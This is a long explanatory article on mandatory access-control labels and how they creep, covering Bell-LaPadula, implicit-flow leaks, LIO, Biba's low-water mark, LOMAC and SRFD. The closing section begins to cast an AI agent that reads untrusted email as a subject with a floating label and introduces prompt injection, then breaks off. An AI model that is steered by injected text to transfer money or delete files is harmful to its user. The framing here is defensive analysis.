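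Labels can rise without a join, because officials have several reasons to choose a high one. An official who classifies too little may get the blame for a leak, while the harm from classifying too much usually falls on other people. Secrecy can also bring power. Anderson quotes Senator Daniel Moynihan's argument that departments hoard information and trade it with one another, so that "secrets become organizational assets". Moynihan's example was Venona, a set of decrypted messages that nobody told President Truman about because the material was considered Army property.

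A 2004 study by JASON, a group that advised the American government through MITRE, also found fault with the incentives in the classification system. As Anderson summarises it, the people who produced classified information weighed risks and benefits very differently from those who used it, and classification came to depend more on the channels for distributing information than on the actual risk. The group concluded that the system was no longer fit for purpose.

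Incentives don't always push labels up. According to the same study, images from Predator drones over Iraq were Unclassified, and the Army for some time sent them unencrypted because it feared that encryption would bring in the National Security Agency's bureaucracy and interfere with the fighting. A join could not have lowered a label this way, so a theory of overclassification based only on the join rule would miss such cases.

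Official audits rarely distinguish labels that come from an author's own judgement from labels that come from a source she had to follow. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 111 classified documents from five offices under the Secretary of Defense. It questioned the classification of 29 of them, or 26 percent, though those labels might have come from either cause. It also found at least one marking error in 92 of the 111. The documents were not a random sample, so the percentages cannot be applied to the whole government, and they are now two decades old.

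An auditor could tell these errors apart by tracing each doubtful label back to its sources. If the sources have correct labels and the new document used only their harmless parts, the rule caused the error. If the first official chose too high a label and later authors copied it, that official made the error and the rule spread it. If no source justifies the label, the last author added it.

The two kinds of drift also reinforce each other. If better training had halved the original Top Secret share in the example with three inputs per job, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the fifth generation would still have been about 70 percent Top Secret, instead of 91 percent. The share nearly triples in each early generation, so halving it at the start delays the rise by only about two-thirds of a generation. Finer labels slow the growth itself, and if each new file inherited its label from only one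 of its three inputs, the Top Secret share would stay at 1 percent.

Some institutions have stopped trying to keep different levels apart on one machine. Anderson reports that most government systems now run "system high", which means everything on a network is treated as having the same level, whether Official, Secret or Top Secret. Hardware became cheap enough to give each level its own machines, which removed much of the reason for complicated labelling software. A session on such a network starts at the network's highest level, so its level cannot rise. But a harmless note written on the Secret network still needs someone's approval before it can leave.

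## How a moving label can leak, and how later systems limited its rise

The simplest way to stop a label from creeping is to keep it fixed. David Bell and Len LaPadula took this approach in 1973, in a model that became the standard for military systems. Under its two rules, a process may not read an object at a higher level or write to an object at a lower level. The second rule, "no write down", closes the write-down gap in ADEPT's published rules. *Multilevel security* calls this rule the model's critical innovation. The rule followed a scare over a Pentagon command system that turned out to be vulnerable to Trojan horses.

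A fixed label can't creep, but someone has to choose it before the work starts. John Woodward, an engineer at the research contractor MITRE, described the difficulty this creates for intelligence analysts in a paper in *Security Labels for Open Systems* (1990), the proceedings of a National Institute of Standards and Technology workshop. An analyst who guesses too low can't open all her sources and may have to log in again at a higher level. If she guesses too high, her report is overclassified and someone has to lower its label before anyone can use it. A cautious analyst always chooses the highest label she is cleared for, which has the same result as ADEPT's original rule.

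### Tranquility

Bell and LaPadula's two rules cover reading and writing, but not when a label may change. John McLean illustrated this gap with an imaginary computer called System Z, which lets a user ask the administrator to temporarily declassify any file. A user with a low clearance can then read every secret on the machine, while the system still obeys both rules. Bell objected that changing a label was not a valid operation in the model, and McLean answered that the model did not include that restriction. McLean (1987) concluded that a definition of security has to cover the changes a system can make as well as the state it starts in.

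Defenders of the model replied that it implicitly included a tranquility principle, which restricts changes to labels. Strong tranquility forbids any change while the system is running, while weak tranquility allows changes that do not violate the security policy. The high-water mark needs the weak version, because a session's label starts low and rises as the session reads data.

*Tranquility and BLP*, a set of University of Texas lecture notes, examines whether a command that raises or lowers labels without restriction would break the policy. Lowering a file's label clearly would. Lowering a process's label is just as bad, because the process could read a secret, drop its label, and write the secret, still in its memory, to a public file. Raising a file's label can also leak information, even though it only reduces who can read the file. If a secret determines whether the label rises, anyone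 who can observe the label learns something about the secret.

### A secret bit in a label

When a program passes on information through its choice of what to do, as in Denning's example, the leak is called an implicit flow. Austin and Flanagan, in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, use a short program to show how implicit flows can defeat a system that raises labels automatically. In slightly simplified form, it reads:

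```
1  y = true
2  z = true
3  if x:  y = false
4  if y:  z = false
5  return z
```

The variable `x` is secret, and `y` and `z` start out public. The system labels each variable separately and makes a variable secret if a program changes it because of a secret.

Suppose `x` is true. Line 3 sets `y` to false and makes it secret. Line 4 does nothing, because `y` is false, so the program returns `z` as true and public. Now suppose `x` is false. Line 3 does nothing, so `y` stays true and public. Line 4 sets `z` to false, and because the test used only a public variable, `z` stays public. In both cases `z` equals `x`, and anyone may read it.

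The rule fails because it raises the label of `y` in only one of the two runs. In the other run, `y` is unchanged, and that reveals the secret, as Sabelfeld and Myers warned could happen.

If a program can look up labels, it doesn't need `z`. It can check the label of `y` after line 3, and if that label is secret, `x` was true.

A refused write can also reveal a secret bit. Hriţcu, Greenberg and colleagues give an example in *All Your IFCException Are Belong To Us*. A program creates an empty value and labels it secret if the bit is true or top secret if it is false, so only the label carries the information. The program then tries to store the value in a place that accepts secret data but not top-secret data. If it can catch the error that a top-secret label causes and carry on, it learns the bit from whether the error occurred.

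Buiras, Stefan and Russo warn in *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* that careless use of changeable labels opens a "high bandwidth covert channel", a way for programs to communicate that the designers never intended. Each run of the short program leaks one bit, so leaking a 1,000-byte file takes 8,000 runs, which a modern processor can finish in well under a second.

A mark for the whole session, like ADEPT's, doesn't have this weakness if the system applies it to every write. The weakness appears when a system labels smaller units to reduce creep, because one variable's label can then rise while its neighbours' labels stay low.

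### Refusing the upgrade

One remedy is the no-sensitive-upgrade check, which prevents a program from changing a public variable while it is acting on a secret. If `x` is true, the system stops the program at line 3, before `y` changes. If `x` is false, the program finishes and returns false.

Someone who sees the program stop still learns that `x` was true. Austin and Flanagan accept this leak, which they put at one bit, or somewhat more if the program produces output as it runs. They aim for termination-insensitive noninterference, which means that changing the secret inputs must not change the public outputs of runs that finish.

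The check also stops programs that leak nothing. Consider this one:

```
1  y = true
2  if x:  y = false
3  y = true
4  return y
```

It always returns true, because line 3 overwrites whatever line 2 did. But if `x` is true, the no-sensitive-upgrade check stops it at line 2.

Austin and Flanagan's alternative, the permissive-upgrade rule, lets the program continue but gives `y` a third label, "partially leaked", which means that the value depends on a secret and that the same variable might be public in another run. A program may overwrite a partially leaked value, so the harmless program now finishes. But a program may not use such a value to decide what to do next, so the first program still stops, one line later than before.

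| First program | `x` false, any rule | `x` true, label simply rises | `x` true, no-sensitive-upgrade | `x` true, permissive-upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `y` after line 3 | true, public | false, secret | stopped at line 3 | false, partially leaked |
| `z` after line 4 | false, public | true, public | | stopped at line 4 |

A programmer can prevent the stop at line 4 by adding an instruction just before the test that makes `y` secret in every run. The test then depends on a secret whatever the value of `x`, so if `x` is false and line 4 changes `z`, `z` also becomes partially leaked. The program finishes, but `z` now needs the same care.

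Austin and Flanagan proved that any run that finishes under the no-sensitive-upgrade check also finishes under their rule. The drawback is that someone has to insert the extra instructions. They proposed first releasing a web application in a version that never stops and lists the places where it needs them, though this version doesn't guarantee against leaks. Once the list stops growing, the developers release a protected version, which may still stop occasionally at a place no earlier user had reached. Austin and Flanagan left testing on large web applications to later work, so they had no figures for how often real programs would stop.

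Stopping a program also gives attackers a way to deny service to other users. Hriţcu and colleagues describe a server that receives pairs of numbers and sends back the larger one. A malicious client sends a pair that is labelled public but contains numbers labelled secret. When the server tries to send the larger number over a public channel, the system shuts the server down for everyone. They call this a poison-pill attack. If the server could catch the error, it could keep running, but the error could then leak a bit of secret information, as in their example with the empty value.

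Their solution is to keep secrets out of the labels, so that an error about a label reveals nothing secret. A program must choose a result's label before it looks at any secret that goes into the result. They took this idea from LIO, a system that goes back to using a single mark for a whole computation.

### LIO and toLabeled

LIO is a library for the programming language Haskell. Each computation has a current label, which covers everything it holds in memory. If $a \sqsubseteq b$ means that label $b$ dominates label $a$, then a computation with current label $l_{\text{cur}}$ that reads data labelled $l_d$ gets the new current label

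$$l'_{\text{cur}} = l_{\text{cur}} \sqcup l_d,$$

and afterwards it can write only to objects whose label $l_e$ satisfies $l'_{\text{cur}} \sqsubseteq l_e$. The first part is ADEPT's history equation. The second part is the check on writing that ADEPT's published rules lacked.

LIO refuses any read that would raise the current label above a limit called the clearance. A programmer can therefore give a low clearance to code she doesn't trust. That code can't read secrets above its clearance, so it can't leak them by any route.

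Below that cap, the label creeps as ADEPT's did. Buiras and colleagues point out that a computation that has read one secret can't even write the number 42 to a public channel. LIO has two tools against this. The first is a sealed value, which has its own label. A program can store a sealed value, pass it on and look at its label. The program's current label rises only if it opens the seal.

The second is a function called `toLabeled`, which runs part of a program as a separate subcomputation:

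1. The caller chooses a label $l$ for the result. This label has to dominate the caller's current label.
2. The subcomputation starts with the caller's current label, which rises as the subcomputation reads.
3. When the subcomputation finishes, LIO checks that $l$ dominates its final label.
4. LIO seals the result with $l$ and restores the caller's old label.

The ADEPT user with a supply list, a decoded message and a reactor report needed three logins to get the right label on each page of notes regardless of the order she worked in. An LIO program could do this by making each page in its own subcomputation and giving the result the input file's label. The program's own label stays where it started until it opens one of the labeled pages.

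Restoring the caller's label resembles the dangerous case in which a process reads a secret and then drops its label. It is safe only if nothing secret returns to the caller unsealed, and a secret could return unsealed in several ways.

The most obvious leak is through the result itself, which is why LIO seals it. The label on the seal could leak too. If LIO used the subcomputation's final label, the subcomputation could read a secret bit and then open a Top Secret file only if the bit was 1. The caller would learn the bit from the label. LIO prevents this by having the caller choose the label $l$ in advance, so it is the same whether the bit is 0 or 1.

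Information can also leak through variables that outlast the subcomputation. In standard LIO these variables have fixed labels, so a subcomputation that has read a secret can't write to a public one. Buiras and colleagues show that a secret can leak if a write is allowed to raise a variable's label. The caller creates a public variable, and the subcomputation writes to it only if a secret bit is true. After LIO restores the caller's label, the caller learns the bit by checking whether the variable is still public.

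The fix gives each variable a second label that protects the first. The second label is set to the current label when the program creates the variable, and it never changes. A computation may raise the variable's first label only if the second label dominates the computation's current label. In the attack, the second label is public and the subcomputation's current label is secret, so LIO blocks the change.

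An error that passed straight from a subcomputation to its caller would also reveal something about what the subcomputation had read. Hriţcu and colleagues, whose language has a construct like `toLabeled`, turn the error into a sealed result. The caller continues as usual and learns of the failure only if it opens that result.

Even then, a subcomputation can leak a secret bit by running forever if the bit is 1, so that the caller never resumes. Neither Hriţcu and colleagues' proofs nor Austin and Flanagan's cover this leak.

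Letting variables' labels rise can also cause label creep again. Buiras and colleagues allowed it for cases such as a web application's log. If the log is public, the program can't record an error message that contains private data. If the log has the highest label, a program that reads it can no longer respond to its users. A log whose label rises when necessary avoids both problems, but the programmer has to raise the label before the program reads anything secret.

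They also offer an automatic version that saves her the trouble by raising the labels of all such variables whenever the current label is about to rise. They acknowledge that this encourages label creep. It also allows another kind of poison pill, because the variables keep their higher labels after `toLabeled` restores the caller's. Untrusted code in a subcomputation could raise the labels of all these variables, and the caller's label would then jump as soon as the caller read its own data. To prevent this, the caller can list the variables that the subcomputation may use.

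### Smaller compartments and finer labels

An older way to limit creep is to start a new process for each task, as ADEPT's users did by logging out. But if the new process needs the earlier task's working data, it has to read that data again and take on the data's label.

The main burden is on developers, who have to divide a program into parts that rarely need each other's secrets. Vassena, Russo and colleagues (2022) describe this as a main drawback of systems with one label per process in *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back*. To make the task easier, researchers built special divisions, such as "event processes" in the Asbestos operating system and "gates" in the HiStar operating system.

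HiStar also changed how a label rises. A thread, the unit of running code in HiStar, has to request a more restrictive label before it reads more restrictive data. Otherwise the system refuses the read, so an accidental read fails instead of raising the label, much as it did for an ADEPT user who had lowered her clearance with RECLASS. The decision to raise the label also depends only on information the thread already has. However, programs have to anticipate what they will need and handle refusals, and a thread that requests one label after another still ends up as high as an ADEPT job would.

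Labelling each value separately avoids much of the creep without dividing the program. It also makes declassification more precise. Hriţcu and colleagues note that a reviewer can see exactly which value someone declassified, whereas with one label per process, all the data the process owns is raised or lowered together. The drawbacks are the implicit flows described above and the extra labels programmers have to write.

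Vassena and colleagues proved that labelling a whole process can be as precise as labelling each value separately, contrary to what researchers had long assumed. They wrote translations in both directions between a language with a label on every value and one with a single current label, and checked by computer that the translated programs behave the same way. Translating from fine labels to a single label works only if the single-label language has something like `toLabeled`. The translation then in effect splits the program into many small compartments.

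The result shows what a careful programmer could achieve with either kind of system, but not how much work it would take or how high labels rise in programs that people actually write. One practical difference was that the security proofs for the language with fine labels were between 43 and 74 percent longer.

In *PRISM*, Owen, Grove and colleagues (2011) combined fine-grained labels with fixed ones. Their system, built at an Australian defence laboratory, runs a separate copy of an ordinary program such as Microsoft Word at each security level. Each piece of text permanently keeps the level of the copy the user typed it in. A small trusted component merges the pieces into one document and removes the higher-level ones before sending the document to a lower level. A Secret comment in an Unclassified report therefore doesn't make the report Secret.

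The labels are right only if users type in the right window. An Unclassified sentence typed in the Secret copy is labeled Secret until someone deliberately changes its level. People working at a lower level can also damage text they can't see. If someone deletes the paragraph around a hidden Secret comment, the comment loses its place in the document. PRISM can mark where higher-level text is hidden, but the markers reveal that the text exists and could themselves carry information.

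### Letting trusted programs lower a label

Most real systems also include trusted subjects, which are programs allowed to break the rule against writing down. The classic example in *Multilevel security* is a word processor that helps an analyst remove the sensitive parts of a Top Secret document so that she can release the rest as Secret.

This is the only remedy so far that can correct a label that is already too high. It is also the riskiest, because a mistake by the analyst or a fault in the program releases a real secret. The program must be part of the trusted computing base, and the Bell-LaPadula rules don't help check it, because its purpose is to break them.

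Designers can also take compartments out of the automatic mechanism. Anderson reports that systems now generally handle them with access lists. This keeps compartments from piling up, but it gives up the protection against Trojan horses.

### Two labels on every file

In the 1980s, MITRE and the Defense Intelligence Agency designed the Compartmented Mode Workstation, a computer for intelligence analysts. An analyst could read Top Secret material in one window and write a Secret report in another, and the workstation stopped her from accidentally pasting Top Secret text into the report. Its designers used both a fixed label and a floating one, for different purposes.

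As Woodward explained, every subject and object had a sensitivity label and an information label. The sensitivity label controlled access and stayed fixed. The information label started at Unclassified and rose as data moved, like a high-water mark, but did not affect access. The sensitivity label always had to dominate the level and compartments in the information label.

Suppose an analyst works at Top Secret with compartments A, B and C so that she can open any source she might need. Her finished report gets a sensitivity label with all three compartments because it could contain material from any of them. But its information label shows only A and B. She can treat that label as what Woodward called a "downgrading hypothesis" and, if she agrees with it, remove C from the sensitivity label.

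The arrangement avoids the worst effect of ADEPT's mark because a rising information label never denies anyone access. It also limits leaks through the moving label, because a process can change an object's information label only if the process's fixed label lets it write to that object.

Information labels still creep. If the analyst opens a document from compartment C in the same process, the information labels of both the process and her report gain C, even if she finds nothing useful in the document. The system resets the process's label only when it clears the data from the process. The sensitivity label is as high as under any fixed-label system until someone lowers it. An analyst in a hurry may also accept the hypothesis without rereading the report and miss a secret she had typed from memory.

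Information labels also carried handling instructions such as NOFORN, which bars release to foreign nationals. If a system treated NOFORN as a compartment, an official who wanted to show one document to one foreign colleague would have to open that document to all foreigners or open all NOFORN documents to the colleague. Woodward suggested another use, giving suspect software a unique marking. Any file the software secretly changed would pick up the marking, so a regular scan could find the file.

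Most of the early praise came from people involved in the project. *Compartmented mode workstation* (Berger, Picciotto and colleagues, 1990) reported that MITRE's prototype met the security requirements in an "operationally useful manner". Woodward, a co-author, wrote the same year that DEC, Harris, IBM, Sun and SecureWare were building commercial versions.

According to Nextgov's *Compartmented Mode Workstations still in demand for secure applications* (1996), an Army office had chosen a desktop system based on a compartmented mode workstation as the trusted workstation for its intelligence analysis, and DEC's version could support up to 2,000 compartments. The article shows demand for workstations that handle several levels at once, but buyers may have wanted the separate windows and cared little about the information labels.

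Owen and colleagues were much more critical. They wrote that these workstations raise files to the highest level of any process that touches them, which "quickly ratchets everything to the highest level" and forces users into frustrating and risky upgrading and downgrading. They gave no measurements, and they were presenting a rival design. Their description also doesn't match Woodward's, in which the label that controls access never floats. They may have had a different version in mind, or meant that information labels rose so far that they were useless as a guide to downgrading.

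Sun eventually dropped the floating label. According to Oracle, which later bought Sun, information labels stopped floating in Trusted Solaris 7. That release kept a place for them but fixed their value at the lowest setting. Oracle's *Transition to the Solaris Trusted Extensions Release* records that the successor system removed the remaining interfaces for information labels and kept only sensitivity labels. The removal fits Owen and colleagues' complaint, but Sun could equally have dropped a working feature because few customers used it.

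## The low-water mark for integrity

A high-water mark protects secrets, but it does not stop bad data from reaching files that people rely on. Kenneth Biba, who worked on an Air Force project to build a secure version of Multics, addressed that problem in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). He inverted the high-water mark and called the result the low-water mark.

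Biba's example was a database of interstate transport routes. Many ordinary programs use it, so nearly everyone should be able to read it. But hardly anyone should be able to change it, because logistics programs would depend on it in a national emergency. No secrecy label meets both requirements. If the label is low, everyone can read the database, but every low-level process can also write to it. Raising the label stops low-level processes from reading the routes but not from changing them, because the Bell-LaPadula rules allow writing to a higher level.

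Biba therefore gave every subject and object an integrity level, separate from its secrecy level. An integrity level reflects how much damage an unauthorized change could cause, just as a secrecy level reflects how much damage disclosure could cause. He suggested using the same names on both scales, so the route database could be Unclassified for secrecy and Top Secret for integrity.

Integrity suffers when a subject reads less trustworthy data and then writes to more trustworthy data, so integrity rules must run in the opposite direction from secrecy rules.

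### Biba's policies

Let $i(s)$ be the integrity level of a subject $s$, and $i(o)$ the level of an object $o$. The low-water-mark policy has three rules:

1. When $s$ reads $o$, its level becomes $i'(s) = \min(i(s), i(o))$.
2. $s$ may modify $o$ only if $i(o) \leq i(s)$.
3. $s_1$ may invoke another subject $s_2$, for example by sending it a wakeup signal, only if $i(s_2) \leq i(s_1)$.

Integrity labels can include compartments, such as logistics or budget control. The minimum of two such labels, the opposite of their join, has the lower of the two levels and only the compartments they share.

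A Top Secret subject that reads a Secret object drops to Secret and can no longer modify Top Secret objects. Reading Top Secret objects afterwards does not raise its level.

The second rule is the check on writing that ADEPT's published rules lacked, but with the direction reversed. In a footnote, Biba wrote that his interpretation of the high-water mark, unlike the earlier policy, forbids writing to less secret objects, and he accepted the criticism that the earlier policy was vulnerable to Trojan horses.

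He also proved that the rules stop contamination that passes through several programs. Suppose that information travels from $o_1$ to $o_{n+1}$ through a chain of subjects, each of which reads one object and then modifies the next. After a subject reads $o_k$, its level is at most $i(o_k)$. It can modify $o_{k+1}$ only if that object's level is no higher than its own, so $i(o_{k+1}) \leq i(o_k)$ at every link, and therefore

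$$i(o_{n+1}) \leq i(o_1).$$

A less trusted file can't affect a more trusted one, however many programs handle the data in between. The proof assumes that the system finishes each read or write before starting another on the same object.

Despite the proof, Biba thought the policy had "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. Each read can shrink the set of objects a subject may modify, which makes general-purpose programs awkward to write. A subject can inadvertently make the objects it needs inaccessible, and the only way to recover is to restart the subject. ADEPT's users had to log out for the same reason.

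He described two alternatives with fixed levels. The ring policy, named after a protection mechanism in the Multics hardware, lets a subject read objects at any level but modify only those at or below its own. This prevents direct tampering, but a trusted program can still read false data and copy it into a trusted file, so each program has to check its own inputs.

The strict integrity policy also refuses any read from a lower level. It is the Bell-LaPadula model with the direction reversed, and it gives the same guarantee about chains of programs as the low-water mark. A refused read doesn't change the subject's level, so the program can continue without the input, but a highly trusted subject can read very little.

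#### Lowering the object

Biba also considered a version in which objects lose integrity as well. A subject may modify any object, and the object's level then becomes

$$i'(o) = \min(i(s), i(o)).$$

If a low-level process overwrites the transport routes with false ones, the database's level falls. The next logistics program to read it either detects the low label or has its own integrity level lowered, but the correct routes are already gone. Biba concluded that this policy makes improper changes apparent but doesn't prevent them, and he judged it ill-suited to computer systems.

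Floating object labels work better for secrecy than for integrity. If a process writes a secret into a public file and the system raises the file's label at once, nobody without clearance has read the secret yet. But if a low-integrity process overwrites a high-integrity file, the write has already damaged the file, and lowering its label doesn't restore the old contents.

Drift is also worst in this version, because subjects and objects lower each other's levels. Biba expected careless use to bring everything down to the lowest level anyone had accessed.

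| Policy | Reading a less trusted object | Writing to a more trusted object | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-water mark for subjects | Allowed, and the subject's level falls | Refused | A subject can lose access partway through its work |
| Low-water mark for subjects and objects | Allowed, and the subject's level falls | Allowed, and the object's level falls | The original contents are lost |
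| Ring | Allowed, with no change of level | Refused | Programs have to check their own inputs |
| Strict integrity | Refused | Refused | Many objects become unreadable |

*Suspicious-Taint-Based Access Control for Protecting OS from Network Attacks* (2016) describes a later system that lowers the labels of only some objects. When a suspicious process writes to a program file, the system marks that file as suspicious too, but it does not mark ordinary data files. A separate rule prevents damage by stopping suspicious processes from writing to important files. The changing labels mainly track programs that an intruder may have brought in.

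Biba's audit version uses the same arithmetic to compute a "corruption level" for each object without refusing any access. This is the integrity level of the least trustworthy information that could have gone into the object. The information labels on the Compartmented Mode Workstation later served a similar advisory purpose for secrecy.

### LOMAC for Linux

Tim Fraser of NAI Labs, a security research group, built a low-water mark for Linux called LOMAC. In *LOMAC*, Fraser (2001) observed that mainstream Unix systems still lacked mandatory controls of this kind after 25 years of successful demonstrations. He suspected that, for typical users, incompatible software, extra administration and disrupted habits outweighed the benefits of protection. In *LWM*, a mailing-list message of September 2000, he wrote that he had prioritized compatibility over quality of protection. He conceded that a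 rival approach, Type Enforcement, was better at limiting each program to the privileges it needs.

LOMAC was a module that an administrator could load into an unmodified Linux 2.2 kernel, the core of the operating system. It intercepted programs' requests to the kernel and refused those that broke its rules. It had only two integrity levels, high and low. System programs, libraries, configuration files and the processes that run the system were high. Users' files and downloads were low, as was any program that had read from the network.

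LOMAC determined each file's level from its path instead of storing a label with the file. It had a list of 25 rules and used the one with the longest matching path. In Fraser's shortened example, everything on the disk is high by default, everything inside `/home` is low, and `/home/httpd` is high again. A file's level never changed. A file with two names in different places could have two levels, so LOMAC blocked the creation of such names while it was running, and administrators had to avoid creating them beforehand.

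A new process inherited the level of the process that started it. When a high process read a low file, LOMAC demoted the process to low, and it never promoted a process. LOMAC didn't need a list of dangerous programs because it treated every network connection as a low file, so a web browser or server became low as soon as it received its first message.

An ordinary login shows how the rules work together:

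1. The first process on the machine starts high, and so do the login programs that descend from it.
2. After checking the password, the login program starts a shell, the program that runs the user's commands. The shell is high too.
3. The shell reads a settings file in the user's home directory. That file is low, so LOMAC demotes the shell.
4. Every program that the user starts from the shell is low from the beginning.

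The home directory of root, the administrator's account, was high, so root's shell stayed high until it read something low. A low process stayed restricted even when it ran as root, so an attacker who took over a web server and gained root's powers still could not replace a system program.

Almost all ordinary work on a LOMAC machine therefore ran at the lowest level. This restricted users little, because the boundary between high and low roughly followed the one between root's files and everyone else's, and ordinary users could not modify root's files anyway. Fraser had also tried three levels, with most users' files in the middle. Users then needed separate text editors for middle and low files and had to choose the right one each time. He left the third level out of the 2001 version.

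#### Trusted programs

Some necessary programs did what LOMAC was supposed to prevent. A program called `pump` received network settings from a remote server and wrote them into protected configuration files. The logging program, `syslogd`, copied messages from low-integrity processes into the protected system log. Fraser put both on a short list of trusted programs that LOMAC never demoted.

He added `sshd`, which lets administrators log in over a network, because LOMAC would otherwise have demoted every remote session and made remote administration impossible. Another trusted program, `lup`, copied low-integrity files into the protected area so that an administrator could install a downloaded update after checking it. This is endorsement, the authorized raising of an integrity label.

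Trust only exempted a program from demotion, so a low process gained nothing by running `lup`. But if an attacker took control of `sshd` while it was running high, LOMAC would not protect the rest of the system. Both `sshd` and `pump` read from the network, where Fraser expected attacks to come from, so LOMAC's protection depended on those programs having no exploitable faults.

#### Speed and compatibility

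Fraser timed the same machines with and without LOMAC. Building the Linux kernel took about 278 seconds with it and 270 without, a difference of 3.1 percent. A web server showed no measurable change. Operations that used LOMAC's checks more heavily slowed more. The rate of file copying fell by 2.8 to 9.5 percent, depending on how much data each operation moved, and the rate of starting programs fell by 16.4 percent. Fraser had not yet optimized the code, which made 25 text comparisons every time it looked up the level of a common directory.

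Fraser's evidence of LOMAC's compatibility was anecdotal and weak. NAI Labs' chief scientist used LOMAC on his workstation until a serious bug forced him to turn it off. Fraser fixed the bug and reinstalled LOMAC but forgot to tell him, and the scientist did not notice for 11 days, until Fraser mentioned it. However, the scientist had used the machine only lightly in that time, and Fraser had made no formal study of users.

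The 2001 version also had known gaps. All files in the shared temporary directory were low, so programs that depended on it, such as the `gcc` compiler, could not work at the high level. LOMAC did not protect low programs from each other, so a compromised server could still destroy users' files. A process could also bypass the checks by memory-mapping a file, which makes the file's contents appear in the process's memory. It could then change the file by writing to that memory, without making a request that LOMAC could intercept.

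### Losing access halfway through a write

Biba warned that subjects could sabotage their own work under the low-water mark, and this became its best-known practical problem. Suppose an administrator runs a program at the high level to rewrite a protected configuration file of 100 lines, and the program takes some of the new lines from a file she downloaded.

| Step | Level after the step | Result |
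|---|---|---|
| Opens the protected file for writing, which erases the old contents | High | Allowed |
| Writes the first 60 lines | High | Allowed |
| Reads the downloaded file | Low | Allowed |
| Tries to write the remaining 40 lines | Low | Refused |

The protected file now has 60 lines, and the old version is gone. A rule for protecting the file has left it damaged, even though each decision followed the rules. The system cannot determine whether the last 40 lines contain anything from the download, so letting the program finish would open a path from untrusted data to protected files.

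Sze, Mital and Sekar (2014) call this self-revocation in *Towards more usable information flow policies for contemporary operating systems*. They explain that most applications can cope when the system refuses to open a file, but not when it refuses a read or write on a file that is already open. The application may crash or leave a corrupted file.

The outcome depends on the order of the steps. If the program had read the download first, LOMAC would have demoted the program before it touched the protected file, then blocked it from erasing the file's old contents.

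Fraser often ran into another form of the problem while testing early versions of LOMAC. Unix users connect programs with pipes, which carry one program's output to the next. He would run `ps`, which lists the processes on the machine, and pipe its output to `less`, which displays text one screen at a time. Both programs and the pipe started high. Then `ps` read some low system information and dropped to low, so it could no longer write to the pipe, and `less` had nothing to display.

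He responded by treating all the programs in one command as a single subject. When `ps` dropped, `less` dropped too, so the data went through. This worked for commands that users typed, but some scheduled background jobs used pipes in ways that did not fit the grouping, so he began experimenting with giving pipes their own levels.

In Biba's model, only the low-water mark policy causes self-revocation. Under the ring and strict policies, a subject's level never changes, so it can't lose access in this way. *Compatible and Usable Mandatory Access Control for Good-enough OS Security* (2016), which presents a rival system, criticizes LOMAC for self-revocation but is too broad in calling the problem an inherent defect of Biba's model.

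### Taking access away

Fraser's LOMAC compared the levels of the process and the file at every write, so a demotion also applied to files the process already had open. This did not work for memory-mapped files, because no request reached LOMAC after the mapping. To close that gap, a system has to find and withdraw a process's mappings when it demotes the process.

FreeBSD, a Unix system related to Linux only by its design, offers this option. *mac_lomac* (2002), the manual page for its version of LOMAC, describes grades from 0 to 65,535 instead of two levels. Each process has a current grade and a range within which it may move. When the process reads an object below its grade, its grade and the top of its range both fall to the object's grade. The process may then modify only objects at or below the new top. Depending on the administrator's settings, the system can also revoke the process's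 access to shared memory-mapped files.

The range also lets a program avoid a permanent demotion. An administrator can attach a second label to a program file so that the program starts at a lower grade but can raise itself again later. This is useful for a program that does risky work first, and it resembles the way an ADEPT user could lower her clearance for part of a session. A special label called "equal" exempts a subject or object from all the rules.

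Withdrawing access reliably is difficult. Developers at IBM proposed SLIM, a Linux module that would revoke a demoted process's write access, even to files it already had open. In an August 2006 exchange on the Linux kernel mailing list, the kernel developer Alan Cox objected that this revocation meant little in many cases, because a program has many ways to get data out of a file it has already opened. One of SLIM's developers replied that most programs start at the right level, and that few of those needing a change hold access that must be revoked. He may have been right about how often the problem arises, but Cox's objection still applied to the remaining cases, and an attacker could create one deliberately. SLIM's developers later explained that where the module could not revoke access, it refused the read that would have caused the demotion.

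FreeBSD's version may not always have worked as described either. Bolshakov (2007), in *LoMAC module*, reported that a process on his FreeBSD 6.1 machine could read a lower-integrity file and still write to a higher-integrity one. Either a mistake in his settings or a fault in the module could explain this one user's result.

Even perfect revocation leaves the half-written configuration file half-written. It makes the low-water mark harder to evade, and so makes self-revocation more certain.

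### Refusing the read that would cause the trouble

Sze and colleagues moved the refusal to an earlier point. Secure Systems Lab's *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, a web page about the resulting Linux module, explains that SRFD refuses to open the less trusted file instead of refusing the writes that follow. For a process working alone, the condition is easy to state. If $W(s)$ is the set of objects that $s$ has open for writing, then reading $o$ would cause self-revocation when

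$$i(o) < \max_{w \in W(s)} i(w).$$

In the example, the protected file is high and already open, and the download is low. SRFD refuses to open the download, so the process stays high and can still write to the protected file. The program doesn't get the new lines it needed, but the error comes when it tries to open a file, and most programs can handle an error then. If the process had no protected file open, it could open the download and be demoted to low.

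SRFD therefore behaves like the low-water mark most of the time and like Biba's strict policy when a demotion would interrupt a write. This condition is harder to check when programs are connected. If one program sends data to another that has a protected file open, demoting the sender either breaks the connection or demotes the receiver too, which then loses access to the file. The receiver's limit therefore has to apply to the sender as well. Secure Systems Lab says that SRFD tracks these limits by following the actual flow of information. Because it doesn't depend on LOMAC's groups of processes, it can also handle sockets, which programs use to communicate with each other and across networks.

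Sze and colleagues report that SRFD slowed the system by a few percentage points and worked with existing applications. They also show that it is an optimal combination of functionality and compatibility under their definitions of those terms, but this result does not measure how often users will be unable to open a file. For example, a program that keeps a protected log open all day could not read any low-integrity data until it closed the log. For most programs, a blocked read still seems better than a damaged file, because the user can close the output and try again.

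### What is still in use

Only FreeBSD's version is still part of a maintained operating system. The FreeBSD 14.0 manual includes *MAC_LOMAC(4)*, but the page dates from February 2012 and doesn't show that anyone is still developing the module. Fraser's original module worked with the Linux 2.2 kernel, which is long obsolete. NAI Labs still described the module on its *Open Source Home* page in early 2002, and it appears to have had no maintained successor on Linux. Sze (2016) describes SRFD as a research prototype, and the laboratory lists tests only on Ubuntu 13.10 and 14.04, released in 2013 and 2014.

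## An AI agent's context as a subject with a floating label

Like the web browsers that LOMAC demoted, an AI agent that reads its user's email takes in untrusted text. Anyone can send the user a message, and the agent that reads it may also be able to transfer money or delete files.

### The agent loop and prompt injection

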